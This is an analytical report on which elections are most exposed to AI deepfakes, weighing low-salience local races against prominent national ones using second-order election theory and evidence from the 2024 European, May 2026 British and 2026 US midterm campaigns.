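# Which elections are most vulnerable to synthetic media manipulation

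## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Synthetic media are audio, video or images that an AI system has generated or substantially altered, whether or not anyone means to deceive with them. *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026), published by NPR, reported that many candidates were using them in their own advertising by September 2026, two months before the US midterm elections. The same tools can make a candidate appear to say or do something they never did. Election researchers and officials have worried for several years that such a fake could change who wins, but they disagree about where. Some expect it in an obscure contest for a city council or state legislature, where few people are watching and a small number of votes can decide the result. Others expect it in a famous national contest, where more is at stake and more people want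 to influence the outcome.

### The two rival claims

The Associated Press published an early statement of the first claim in June 2024. *'Congress is pathetic'* (Swenson, Merica and Burke, 2024) opens with Adrian Perkins, who lost the 2022 race for mayor of Shreveport, Louisiana. A rival political action committee, a group that raises and spends money on campaigns, had paid for a television commercial that put Perkins's face on an actor's body. The actor played a high school student whose principal scolded him for failing to keep communities safe and create jobs. Perkins had too little money and too few staff to answer the ad, so his campaign ignored it.

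Swenson and colleagues' interviewees gave several reasons to expect more such cases in small races. Josh Lawson of the Aspen Institute said that slight shifts matter more in close, low-profile contests and that fewer people are there to correct a false story. A local campaign may have a handful of staff, while a presidential campaign can end with thousands. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia thought that voters might believe a fake more readily if they do not know the candidates, and local news outlets that could have introduced the candidates have been closing. He contrasted these races with the 2024 New Hampshire presidential primary, in which a robocall imitated President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting. Journalists reported that fake quickly, and the people behind it faced serious consequences. The Atlantic Council (2024), a Washington think tank, also suggested in October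 that down-ballot elections might be less resilient than the presidential one.

Shreveport is weak evidence for all this. The ad was satire and carried a label disclosing the use of "deep learning computer technology", and Perkins called it one of many reasons for the defeat. The case shows that a small campaign could not afford to answer an attack, but not that the ad fooled anyone or decided the race. Larger campaigns may not be much better prepared. More than a dozen members of Congress told reporters for NOTUS's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren’t Prepared* that they had no emergency plan for election deepfakes.

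The rival claim is that famous races attract more and better fakes. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, gives one reason: abundant public footage of politicians makes high-quality fakes of them easy to produce. Another reason is that famous races get more attention. The leading example in Walker's (2026) article on the risks of AI campaign ads, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, came from the US Senate race in Texas between Ken Paxton and James Talarico.

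The material campaigns produce themselves also offers slight evidence. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran detection software over the websites, emails and X posts of US candidates from 2023 to 2025 and scored each campaign from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (all AI content). Candidates for Congress scored about 16 percent higher than candidates for state legislatures, a difference of only 0.01 on the scale. Most of this material was ordinary campaign content, so it reveals little about who makes fakes or what they fake. The 2024 presidential race gave little support to the rival claim, though it should have been the best case for it. Shortly before the vote, the R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* described fakes of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump as "few and inconsequential".

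Both claims can be true at once, because the first is about what happens after someone targets a race with a fake, and the second is about how often people do that and how good the fakes are.

### Terms

A *deepfake* is a piece of synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. One example is a 2026 fake of Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia pledging loyalty to the Senate minority leader, Chuck Schumer (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2026). Plenty of synthetic media are not deepfakes. Glenn Cook, a candidate for the Georgia legislature in 2024, filled a campaign website with AI-generated pictures of smiling residents who did not exist, and used a clone of Cook's own voice to read policy positions. Researchers' definitions, collected in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025), differ on whether a deepfake has to deceive. A definition that does not require deception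 suits elections better, because it covers cases like the Shreveport ad, which was labeled but still showed Perkins in a scene that never took place.

A *cheapfake* is a misleading clip or image made without AI, by ordinary editing or false captioning. One example is a speech slowed down until the speaker sounds drunk. Cheapfakes are the baseline for judging how much deepfakes add. Simon and Altay argue in *Generative AI and elections* that people who spread falsehoods keep using crude methods because they work well enough, so a more realistic fake may add little.

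*Salience* is the amount of attention voters and the media give an election. A presidential election gets a lot, while a school board election usually gets almost none. A *down-ballot race* is a contest for an office below the most prominent one being filled, such as a state legislative seat when voters are also choosing a governor. In a *low-information race*, most voters know little about the candidates or the ballot question, as when they choose between two judges they have never heard of.

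A *party cue* is the party label, which lets a voter choose without knowing anything else about a candidate. A lifelong Democrat who has heard of neither candidate for the state senate can still vote for the Democrat, and a fake about that candidate has to outweigh the voter's party loyalty to change that vote. Voters lack this cue in the many American city elections where ballots carry no party labels, and in party primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party. Political scientists use a related term, *second-order election*, for an election in which people see less at stake than in the one that decides who governs the country.

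### What the tools can do in late 2026

Voice cloning, the imitation of a particular person's voice by an AI system, now requires only 3 to 10 seconds of recording, according to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026). That weakens the argument that candidates with more footage are easier to imitate, at least for audio. A senator has thousands of hours of recorded speech, but a council candidate's voice can be cloned from perhaps the only recording available, a single answer at a public forum.

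The clones are good but not perfect. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker. Listeners accepted a clone as the person it imitated in 59 percent of responses, compared with only 69 percent for a second genuine recording of that person and 26 percent for a recording of somebody else. All the speakers were celebrities, although listeners failed to identify them in most trials. Earlier research that Tang and Groh cite found that people match unfamiliar voices much less accurately than familiar ones. Voters have no memory of an obscure candidate's voice to check a fake against, but they also will not recognize the voice, so something else has to tell them who is supposed to be speaking.

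*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) had three listeners hear a real recording next to a voice clone speaking the same words and pick the one they thought was real. Listeners would pick a perfect clone half the time. They picked clones from the best of several publicly available systems in 35.6 percent of rounds, and clones from the other systems far less often. This is a harder test than a clone would normally face in an election, because voters normally hear the fake alone.

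Video has improved quickly too. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes built-in sound as a baseline expectation and 15 to 30 seconds as the standard clip length. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, announced on November 5, 2026, makes clips of up to 15 seconds in which the lips match the speech. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) notes that people can make 15-second clips at no extra cost through Google Vids. Developers pay $0.07 per second at standard high definition, according to *谷歌 Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash 发布* (杨, 2026) on the Chinese technology site DoNews, so a full-length clip costs them about a dollar. The clip carries an invisible watermark that identifies it as AI-generated.

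Synthetic media is now so cheap to make that production costs no longer protect small races. Brady Smith, a Republican strategist, told The Express Tribune (2026) that down-ballot candidates and local political groups were already using the technology. Reaching the right voters with a clip can still be expensive.

### The steps a fake must pass

A fake has to get through five steps to change an election result. In Simon and Altay's shorter version of this reasoning, someone must make the content, people must see it, and it must persuade them. Correction can interrupt the sequence at any point, so it is not a separate step, but it can do less the later it comes.

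| Step | What has to happen | What correction can still do afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Someone makes a fake about this race and releases it | A platform or broadcaster can remove it before many voters see it |
| Reach | People who can vote in the race see or hear it | A warning can get to them before they accept it |
| Belief | They think it is genuine, or accept the impression it gives | A credible denial can change their minds |
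| Effect | They change their choice of candidate, or their decision to vote | They can change back, until they cast a ballot |
| Margin | The changed votes are enough to alter the winner | A court or election authority can order a new vote |

Not every fake of a candidate is an attempt in this sense, because some serve aims that don't require changing a vote. In October 2026 the FBI warned of scammers who cloned candidates' voices to steal money and voters' data (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*).

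Simon and Altay call reach "the main bottleneck", and evidence from Canada is consistent with this. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) reports that most deepfakes in the federal election came from accounts with little visibility and reached only small audiences. An audience too small to matter in a national election could be large in a town of 5,000 people, but only if its members live there, and online audiences are usually scattered.

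Belief is the least clear-cut of the five. A viewer in Shreveport could know that Mayor Perkins had never sat in that principal's office and still think worse of him after watching. The effect can be a *persuasion effect*, which changes which candidate or side a person votes for, or a *turnout effect*, which changes whether the person votes at all. A memorable ad does not necessarily have either effect. Brumfiel reported that it was still unclear whether the AI ads of 2026 would bring voters to the polls.

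Failure at any one step is enough to stop the fake. A flawless video that nobody in the district sees changes nothing, and neither does one that moves 300 votes in a race with a margin of 3,000. In terms of probability, the chance that a fake changes the result is a product:

P(result changes) = P(attempt) × P(reach) × P(belief) × P(effect) × P(margin)

Each factor is the chance that the fake passes that step, given that it passed the earlier ones, and it already accounts for any correction along the way. If any factor is zero, the product is zero. A fake with a 50 percent chance at every step would succeed only about 3 percent of the time.

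The formula also shows how both rival claims can be true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fake, once released, has a 1 in 50 chance of changing the result of a council race and a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the result of a Senate race. A released fake is then twenty times as likely to change the council result. But if someone is certain to release a fake in the Senate race, and only one council race in a hundred is ever targeted, the overall chance of a changed result is 1 in 1,000 for the Senate race and 1 in 5,000 for the council race. The dispute is about the real numbers, above all the chance of an attempt.

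### Low salience, low information and lateness

Salience, information and lateness can vary separately, though people who worry about small races often treat them as one. Salience is how much attention a race gets, information is what voters know, and lateness is how little time remains before they vote.

A presidential primary can be highly salient while most voters know almost nothing about a newcomer who has just risen in the polls. A small-town mayor seeking a fifth term may get no press coverage even though half the electorate has met the mayor. The New Hampshire robocall came late, two days before one of the most closely watched votes in the country. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that the use of deepfakes was largely limited to short periods, such as pre-election media blackouts and border skirmishes, when people's perceptions were contested and changing fast. Public attention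 can be at its height during such periods.

Low information, lateness and low salience also affect different steps. Low information matters mostly for belief and effect, because voters who know little have less to weigh against a fake. Lateness mainly shortens the time for correction. Low salience means that fewer people attack the race and fewer voters share the fake, but also that fewer journalists are there to expose it. A race's obscurity alone therefore doesn't determine how vulnerable it is.

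### Two meanings of "vulnerable"

Calling an election vulnerable can mean that a fake has a fair chance of changing its result, or that this chance is large when weighted by what the winner can do in office. The two meanings can rank elections in opposite orders. Suppose a fake has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing who wins a town council seat and a 1 in 20,000 chance of changing who becomes governor. By the first meaning, the council seat is twenty times more vulnerable. For the second, budget can serve as a crude measure of an office's power. If the council controls $20 million a year and the governor $20 billion, the weighted figures are $20,000 for the council seat and $1 million for the governorship, making the governorship fifty times more vulnerable.

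Small races are also numerous. If 1,000 council seats each independently faced that same 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance that a fake would change the result in at least one would be about 63 percent. Someone can therefore expect a deepfake to decide a local election somewhere and still think that any particular local election is safe.

The power at stake in an election also does not always follow its salience. A single state legislative seat may get little coverage yet decide which party controls the chamber, and with it the state's budget and election laws. Such a race could rank high by both meanings of "vulnerable" if someone thought to attack it.

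## Second-order elections and what they predict about deepfakes

Political scientists were studying elections that voters care little about long before deepfakes existed. The best-known account of such elections, Reif and Schmitt's *Nine Second-Order National Elections* (1980), concerns the first direct elections to the European Parliament, held in June 1979 in the nine countries then in the European Community. Reif and Schmitt argued that these were really nine simultaneous national contests rather than one European contest, and that each was a second-order election.

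### The argument from 1979

Reif and Schmitt called the decisive contest in each country its first-order election. This is the national parliamentary election in a parliamentary system and the presidential election in a presidential one. Less is at stake in second-order elections, which include municipal elections, regional elections, and by-elections to fill a single vacant seat. The 1979 European Parliament election was an extreme case, because the Parliament had very little power and no government depended on its majority.

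Low stakes led Reif and Schmitt to four predictions:

- Turnout should fall, because fewer people think the election is worth the trouble and a quiet campaign leaves some unaware of it.
- Small and new parties should gain. A voter who backs a large party when the government is at stake can now afford to vote for the party they actually prefer.
- More people should spoil their ballots in protest.
- Parties in national government should lose votes, especially around the middle of their term, when governments tend to be least popular. Some of their supporters stay at home, and others vote for the opposition as a warning without changing their basic loyalty.

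The 1979 results fitted most of these predictions. Turnout was lower than at the last national election in eight of the nine countries. It fell by 2.4 percentage points in Belgium, where voting was compulsory, and by 43 points in the United Kingdom. The exception was Luxembourg, which held its national election on the same day. The large parties' combined vote share also fell in eight countries. The predicted rise in spoiled ballots occurred in only five of the eight countries with figures.

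Reif and Schmitt counted the prediction about governing parties as correct in seven of eight countries. Ireland's governing party lost about 16 points, but the losses in Belgium and France were under half a point. They also counted the United Kingdom as a correct case, even though the Conservatives, who had won a general election a month earlier, gained 4.5 points, because they expected voters to back a new government even more strongly just after electing it.

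### Later tests and criticisms

*National electoral cycles and European elections 1979 and 1984* (Reif, 1984) found that governing parties lost again in 1984, whether left or right, for or against European integration. Researchers have repeated the test after every European election since, and *Explaining the outcome* (De Sio, Russo and Franklin) concluded that second-order factors still mattered in 2019. But turnout rose exceptionally that year, which is hard to explain if voters simply see little at stake.

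One criticism is that European elections now have higher stakes. The European Parliament now shares the power to make EU law, so people have more reason to vote on European questions than they did in 1979. Some already did so then. In Britain, Denmark and France, where membership was controversial, Reif and Schmitt found that parties clearly for or against it did better than ambiguous ones, with two exceptions among 19 parties.

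Local circumstances matter as well. Reif and Schmitt cited an analysis of 67 West German state elections in which a model built on national politics explained only 47 percent of the variation in results.

The theory of second-order elections is about stakes and election results. It doesn't cover what individual voters know or how readily they believe a recording, so anything it implies about deepfakes is an inference.

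### What the theory implies for a fake

Several of those inferences suggest that second-order elections are more exposed. Reif and Schmitt argued that campaigning matters more in them than in first-order elections, because the media and voters pay so little attention otherwise. A fake may therefore have more influence too. Votes may also be easier to change, since someone who feels free to try a small party or punish the government probably needs less persuading than someone choosing a prime minister. Low turnout could add to the risk if many people are undecided about whether to vote, because a fake might then change turnout without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates.

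In some respects, second-order elections may be less vulnerable to deepfakes. Reif and Schmitt also noted that voters in these elections consider campaign news less important, and people who ignore genuine campaign material will probably ignore much of the fake material too. Low stakes give most attackers less reason to interfere, although a rival candidate for mayor may care a great deal about the result.

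The party cue also offers protection. A voter who uses a council election to punish the prime minister is hardly choosing between the local candidates, so a fake about one of them may not matter. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) describes party loyalty as a filter, often formed early in life, through which people take in political information. The filter may be weaker in local politics. In a survey that Reif and Schmitt used, 63 percent of respondents in Great Britain thought parties should play a very important role in national politics, but only 47 percent thought so for local politics. The local figure was lower than the national one in every country surveyed.

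If people vote on national grounds, a fake of a national leader could do more damage in a local election than a fake of a local candidate. Suppose a deepfake of a prime minister makes the governing party lose one vote in a hundred in every council seat it contests. Some of its candidates could then lose their seats without appearing in a fake themselves. By this reasoning, the fakes that circulate before second-order elections should mostly show national figures.

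### Stakes, information and party cues in different elections

Low stakes, limited voter knowledge and strong party cues often occur together in European Parliament elections, but in other contests one can occur without the others. The table shows typical cases, and individual elections can differ a lot from them.

| Type of election | Stakes | What voters know | Party cue | Main implication for a fake |
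|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | Moderate: shapes EU law but no national government | Little about most candidates, more about national parties | Strong | A fake of a party leader matters more than one of a candidate |
| Regional or devolved | Moderate to high | Leaders are familiar, most candidates are not | Strong | Similar, but attackers have more to gain |
| Local, with party labels | Low nationally, sometimes high locally | Usually little, except about long-serving mayors | Fairly strong | Party loyalty offers some protection |
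| By-election | Usually low, occasionally very high | Often a lot if national media cover it | Strong | Attackers can concentrate on one seat |
| Largely ceremonial presidency | Little power, much prestige | Often a lot | Often weak | Candidates' personal reputations matter more |
| Party primary | Depends on the office | Anything from very little to a lot | None between candidates | Party loyalty cannot protect a candidate |
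| Referendum | Anything from minor to historic | Depends on the question | Indirect, through parties' recommendations | A fake can target the proposal or its supporters |
| Non-partisan contest | Usually low nationally | Usually little | None on the ballot | Voters have little to weigh against a fake |

A second-order election is not always a low-information race. Ireland's presidency is largely ceremonial, but its 2025 election was a national contest between well-known politicians. Someone still released a deepfake of one of them, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. A by-election can even have first-order stakes. Before the Makerfield by-election in June 2026, Cooke (2026) reported in The Independent that the result could decide Britain's next prime minister, because people widely expected Andy Burnham to challenge Keir Starmer if elected.

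Primaries can have high stakes, but voters can't use party labels to choose between the candidates. Where one party dominates a district, its primary may effectively decide who wins the seat. Field experiments suggest that campaigns persuade people more easily in primaries and ballot measures than in general elections. A non-partisan race for a little-known office has the weakest protection against manipulation, but its low stakes may still keep attackers away.

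### The European Parliament elections of June 2024

The European Parliament elections of June 6–9, 2024 were a large test of these predictions. About 18,400 candidates competed for 720 seats, or roughly 26 per seat, according to the European Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025). Few voters could have known much about most of them. Voters in countries such as France, Germany and Spain did not need to, because they voted for a party's whole list.

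The best running count comes from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network that collects monthly figures from fact-checking organizations across the EU and Norway. EDMO's *EU-related disinformation keeps growing before the EU Parliament elections* (2024) reports that 59 of their 1,643 fact-checking articles in the month before the vote concerned AI-generated content. Its *Post-election disinformation suggests election rigging in June* (2024) gives a June figure of 67 of 1,750. Both shares are about 4 percent.

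These counts cover articles on every subject, so they don't show how many election fakes there were. Several fact-checkers may write about the same fake, and many fakes had nothing to do with the vote. EDMO's example for June was a video with a cloned voice, made to look like a news agency's report, about a supposed ban on Slovak flags at the European football championship.

People were still interested in spreading falsehoods about the EU, even though the AI share was low. EDMO's *Final Report* (2024) shows that such stories rose from 5 percent of fact-checking articles in January 2024 to 15 percent in May. Some of them required no AI but could have reduced turnout or led people to spoil their ballots. One claim in Italy was that low turnout would trigger a referendum on leaving the EU. False claims in Germany and Spain encouraged people to sign their ballots or vote more than once, which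 would have made their votes invalid.

A more detailed sample shows similar results. Rodríguez-Pérez, Sánchez-del-Vas and Tuñón-Navarro (2025), in *From Fact-Checking to Debunking*, analyzed 487 items that 32 fact-checking organizations had rated false or misleading in the two weeks on either side of the vote. Text was the main format in 54 percent, video in 31 percent and audio in 1.4 percent, or seven items. The most common technique, used in 59 percent, was to put genuine material in a false context. Manipulated content, a category broader than AI, made up 7.8 percent. Only 37 percent of the items were directly about EU politics, and Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues suggest that a campaign centered on national issues could be one reason. They also warn that the sample includes only what fact-checkers chose to examine, so sophisticated AI fakes could be missing.

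Researchers who looked for AI content found it mostly in the parties' own campaigns. *The GenAI Factor at the Ballot Box* (Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón, 2024) drew on researchers in eight countries and found no significant or widespread use of it. In France, the organization AI Forensics identified 51 instances of AI imagery during May and June, most of them linked to two far-right parties. In Italy, Matteo Salvini and the Lega party published 19 posts with AI images. Most of these images were unlabeled illustrations, such as invented scenes about migration, and did not show real people doing things they had never done.

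The deepfakes that did circulate relied on national fame. TikTok accounts used face-swapping to present three invented relatives of Marine Le Pen and Marion Maréchal, which the anonymous creator called a social experiment. Some of their videos drew more than 600,000 views. Other videos showed Emmanuel Macron dancing in a nightclub. In February, almost four months before the vote, another fake used a journalist's cloned voice to claim that Macron had cancelled a trip to Kyiv because of an assassination plot. Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón's cases include no comparable deepfake of an obscure candidate. This fits the prediction about national figures, but fakes of obscure people are also harder for researchers to find.

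The EU's own assessment after the vote was similar. Brussels Signal's *No evidence of major disinformation incidents during EU elections Commission admits* (2024) quoted a July report that found no major or systemic incidents.

Poland allows a rough comparison of a first-order and a second-order election in the same country. Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón reported that AI content played a role in its October 2023 national parliamentary election but was minimal in its European campaign. In *Even without a flood of deepfakes, disinformation still overshadowed this year’s EP-elections* (2024), Hungarian fact-checkers at Lakmusz also contrasted the European vote with the national elections in Poland and Slovakia. These comparisons support the idea that low stakes reduce the motive to make fakes, although they rest on a handful of cases and not on matched counts.

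Another explanation is that the available tools were still limited, which is why EDMO had expected few AI fakes before the European vote. The share of articles related to AI later rose about fourfold, reaching 16 percent in December 2025, when EDMO (2026) counted a record 252 out of 1,605. In June 2026 it was 15 percent (210 of 1,361), according to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). No EU-wide election took place in either month, and EDMO attributed the June increase mainly to AI-generated videos of football fans. People evidently make fakes about whatever is attracting attention. The low 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to the 2029 European election, even if voters think no more is at stake than last time.

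### The British elections of May 2026

Britain held another large set of second-order elections on May 7, 2026, by which time deepfake tools had improved. PoliticsHome's *The May elections face a threat from disinformation* (2026) listed 5,014 council seats, 129 seats in the Scottish Parliament and 96 in the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Both parliaments have substantial powers, so the stakes varied widely among that day's elections.

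The think tank Demos commissioned Opinium to run a poll on AI in the campaign. According to Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation*, the company surveyed 2,005 UK adults online between April 30 and May 6 and weighted the answers to represent the population. It also added respondents in Scotland and Wales to reach 1,000 in each. Thirty percent said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated content about an election candidate or politician online in the month before the elections. Cooke reported that another 39 percent were unsure, and that 16 percent had seen such content more than five times. Demos warned of a "democratic emergency".

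The poll is good evidence that many people believed they had encountered political AI content, but weaker evidence of how many actually had, because respondents can mistake genuine videos for fakes and miss convincing fakes. In a separate YouGov survey, reported in Newswav's *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’*, only 3 percent said they found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine or AI-generated.

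These errors can be large enough to make the true figure very uncertain. The share of people who report seeing AI content is

reported share = (true share × detection rate) + ((1 − true share) × false alarm rate)

The detection rate is the chance that someone who saw AI content says so, and the false alarm rate is the chance that someone who saw none says they did. Suppose the detection rate is 60 percent and the false alarm rate is 20 percent. If 30 percent of respondents say they saw AI content, then 25 percent actually did. With rates of 40 and 10 percent, the same 30 percent would mean that 67 percent did. These rates are invented, but they show why the sampling error of about two points for a poll of this size understates the uncertainty.

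The 30 percent figure also does not measure how many people AI content deceived. People who reported seeing a deepfake had decided by the time of the survey that it was one, so the survey would miss the fakes that worked best. The question also covered labeled videos, obvious jokes, and politicians who were not standing for election.

Most of the people named in the answers were not local candidates. Donald Trump came first, at 45 percent, followed by Keir Starmer at 36 percent and Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, at 27 percent. These percentages must refer to the people who had seen AI content, since they exceed the share of the whole sample who had. Of that group, 56 percent said the content showed its subject negatively. These results are what the second-order theory predicts, except that Trump's lead probably reflects his fame more than any connection with British councils.

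A national poll would also miss most fakes aimed at small races. Suppose 5,000 people in one town saw a deepfake of a council candidate. In a country of about 55 million adults, a sample of 2,005 would include on average 0.18 of those people, so most such polls would include none. The list of famous names therefore does not rule out deepfakes of local candidates.

Fact-checkers' records help a little with this problem. Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) describes the British fact-checking charity's five weeks of work on the elections. Its AI cases included two that drew on national party politics. One was a fake image of Sarah Pochin, a Reform UK member of the national parliament, and the other was a video of invented voters explaining their choices. All but one of the "voters" backed Reform UK, and the remaining one backed another party, Restore. Full Fact identified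 the video as fake partly from an invisible watermark left by Google's AI tools.

An independent candidate in Glasgow Southside shared AI-generated videos, labelled "illustrative", of campaign events that had never happened. In another case, the Scottish National Party edited a genuine photograph of its leader, John Swinney, and distortions in the picture led some people to suspect that the whole event was fake.

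Full Fact's biggest investigation of the campaign was about local leaflets, not AI. It found more than a dozen with misleading or poorly supported claims about how people were likely to vote, often presented as bar charts. The leaflets exploited voters' uncertainty about which parties had a chance in their ward. Party labels do not resolve that uncertainty, even for voters who know which party they prefer, and there is often no good local polling to check a chart against.

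Some voters used chatbots to try to fill such gaps. Lepper (2026) reported in *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates* that one in five voters had used an AI service to find information about the elections. When Demos tested several services before the Scottish vote, more than a third of the answers contained factual errors, including an invented expenses scandal. These answers are text rather than synthetic media in the sense used here, but they show that voters can receive false information about a candidate even when nobody has tried to manipulate the election.

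Full Fact does not describe a deepfake smear of a council candidate, but with thousands of people standing it could easily have missed one. It used software to monitor many candidates' social media accounts and relied on readers to report what they saw locally. A fake shared only in a private group could escape both methods. Around the end of May, the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, began a pilot project to detect deepfakes and map the scale of the problem. It did not expect findings for at least six months.

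## Which races deepfakes have been aimed at

The best-known deepfakes have come from prominent races, but those are also the races where people look for them. A study that started from a list of candidates rather than from reported incidents found that campaigns for different offices differed little in how much AI content they published.

### Lists of incidents from 2024

WIRED magazine kept a list of known AI uses in elections around the world in 2024. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan sorted its 78 cases by whether someone had meant to deceive, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They found no deceptive intent in 39. Many of these were ordinary campaigning, such as when a California candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a voice clone to read to voters. Of the other 39, four were financial scams that used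 politicians' likenesses and 35 were political deception.

Besides deepfakes, this collection includes chatbots' wrong answers to voters' questions and a video that used a hired actor and no AI. Another list, which the German Marshall Fund started in September 2023, had only 133 entries. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such low numbers could mean either that fakes were rare or that the lists missed many of them.

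The News Literacy Project, which documented falsehoods about the 2024 US election, found seven times as many cheapfakes as AI fakes. The fact-checking site PolitiFact concluded that AI did not play an outsized role in that election's misinformation.

Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. They take this as a sign that AI changed little. Their argument is more convincing for Senate campaigns than for school board races, where a few hundred dollars may be a large part of a candidate's budget. Their review sorts cases by purpose and cost, not by office, so it cannot show how many of the 35 deceptions concerned small races.

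### AI ads in the 2026 US midterms

The record for paid advertising is more systematic. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a research group that tracks US political ads, published its first count of AI ads on broadcast television, streaming television and online. The researchers searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, followed news reports and watched for obvious deepfakes. By September, when the group published *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), its coding staff were also flagging ads that looked AI-made for the team to confirm. The spending figures are estimates from the ad-tracking company AdImpact.

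The October count found AI ads in 34 states. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the fullest account of that count, and the table shows it alongside the two earlier counts.

| Count published | Ads | Estimated spending | Share of ads from Republican or conservative sponsors | Share from Democratic or liberal sponsors | Share with an AI disclaimer |
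|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| October 15 (ads through October 11) | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The researchers had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns. Part of the rise during 2026 must come from better searching, because staff had only started coding ads in May. But 20 of the first 33 ads had first run since the start of April, so use was clearly growing too. Better searching may also explain why the share of ads with a disclaimer fell, because the first count relied heavily on disclaimers to find ads, which would have made labeled ads look more common than they were.

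Republican sponsors accounted for 88 percent of the October spending, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan project, attributed the gap to the Republican Party's more favorable view of the technology.

Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported the final total after the election, citing an article from the journalism institute Poynter. Deck describes the total as more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which matches the Wesleyan baseline, so it probably continues the same series. Deck also attributes 90 percent of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups, but this figure may describe spending instead, since it is closer to the October share of spending than to the share of ads. If the series is the same, about $50 million,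 or more than a quarter of the total, was added after October 11, when little time remained to answer an ad.

These sums are still a small part of American campaign advertising. In late October, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put spending for the whole cycle above $7 billion, so the AI ads that researchers identified made up less than 3 percent of it.

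The September release divides the ads by party and disclaimer but not by office. Large races seem to dominate, because the October figures average about $620,000 per ad, which few city council candidates could pay. But a few very expensive ads could have raised that average, so some of the 220 may have been cheap local ones. The examples that researchers and reporters chose to describe also come mostly from major contests. One ad in the Maine governor's race showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted the candidate on the back.

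### The fake Talaricos

The Texas Senate race produced the most prominent series of deepfakes. In February, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that candidates in the state's primaries were using AI ads to mock opponents and dramatize attacks. In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released a realistic deepfake of the Democrat James Talarico reading his own old social media posts aloud. The words "AI-generated" appeared in the lower right-hand corner, in type that The Express Tribune called easy to miss.

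In June, Governor Greg Abbott posted an image of what appeared to be a female Talarico, and Google's Gemini found that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of it. That month, the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported that Citizens for Sanity, a Republican political action committee, had paid a six-figure sum for a campaign featuring a singing Talarico in a 15-second parody of "My Favorite Things". Around the start of September, the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, released an ad in which a fake Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a monologue on God and gender. Talarico responded publicly, "They are lying about a candidate in this race."

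A party committee, a political action committee, a governor and the opposing candidate openly sponsored these fakes, whereas election officials usually fear an anonymous recording that passes for genuine. Some of the material was also too absurd for many viewers to take literally. The March video is harder to classify because Talarico had once written the words in it, and only the performance was fake. A viewer who missed the small label would have been wrong only in thinking that he had filmed it.

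Advertisers spent $96 million on the Texas race in the two weeks to October 11, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). A race with that much money attracts every kind of attack ad, so the number of AI ads in it is weak evidence about whether deepfakes suit large races particularly well.

### AI content in candidates' own material

Gueorguieva and colleagues started instead with a list of 12,977 candidates for Congress, state legislatures, governor, state attorney general or mayor. They found enough websites, X posts and emails to score 7,144 campaigns.

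A commercial detector, Pangram, rated the AI content of each text from 0 to 1, with longer texts counting for more. An OpenAI model labeled each image as AI-generated or not. The two results combine into one score:

campaign score = (text items ÷ all items) × text score + (images ÷ all items) × share of images labeled AI

A campaign with 20 texts averaging 0.05 and 80 images, 8 of them labeled AI, would score 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.09. Images dominate the score of any campaign that posts a lot of them, and they are also the less certain part of it. In a check on 340 images from an earlier study, the model's labels matched that study's 78 percent of the time, and most of the model's errors were missed AI images.

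The detectors flagged 7.6 percent of texts and 6.1 percent of images. Gueorguieva and colleagues then manually examined 505 X posts with flagged images and found no disclosure of AI use.

Average scores differed little between offices in 2024. US Senate candidates, among the most famous on the list, had the lowest average, at 0.050. The averages were 0.055 and 0.057 for the two chambers of state legislatures, 0.060 for mayoral candidates, 0.062 for US House candidates and 0.066 for candidates for governor. The US House average rose to 0.135 in 2025, but only 12 candidates ran in that year's special elections.

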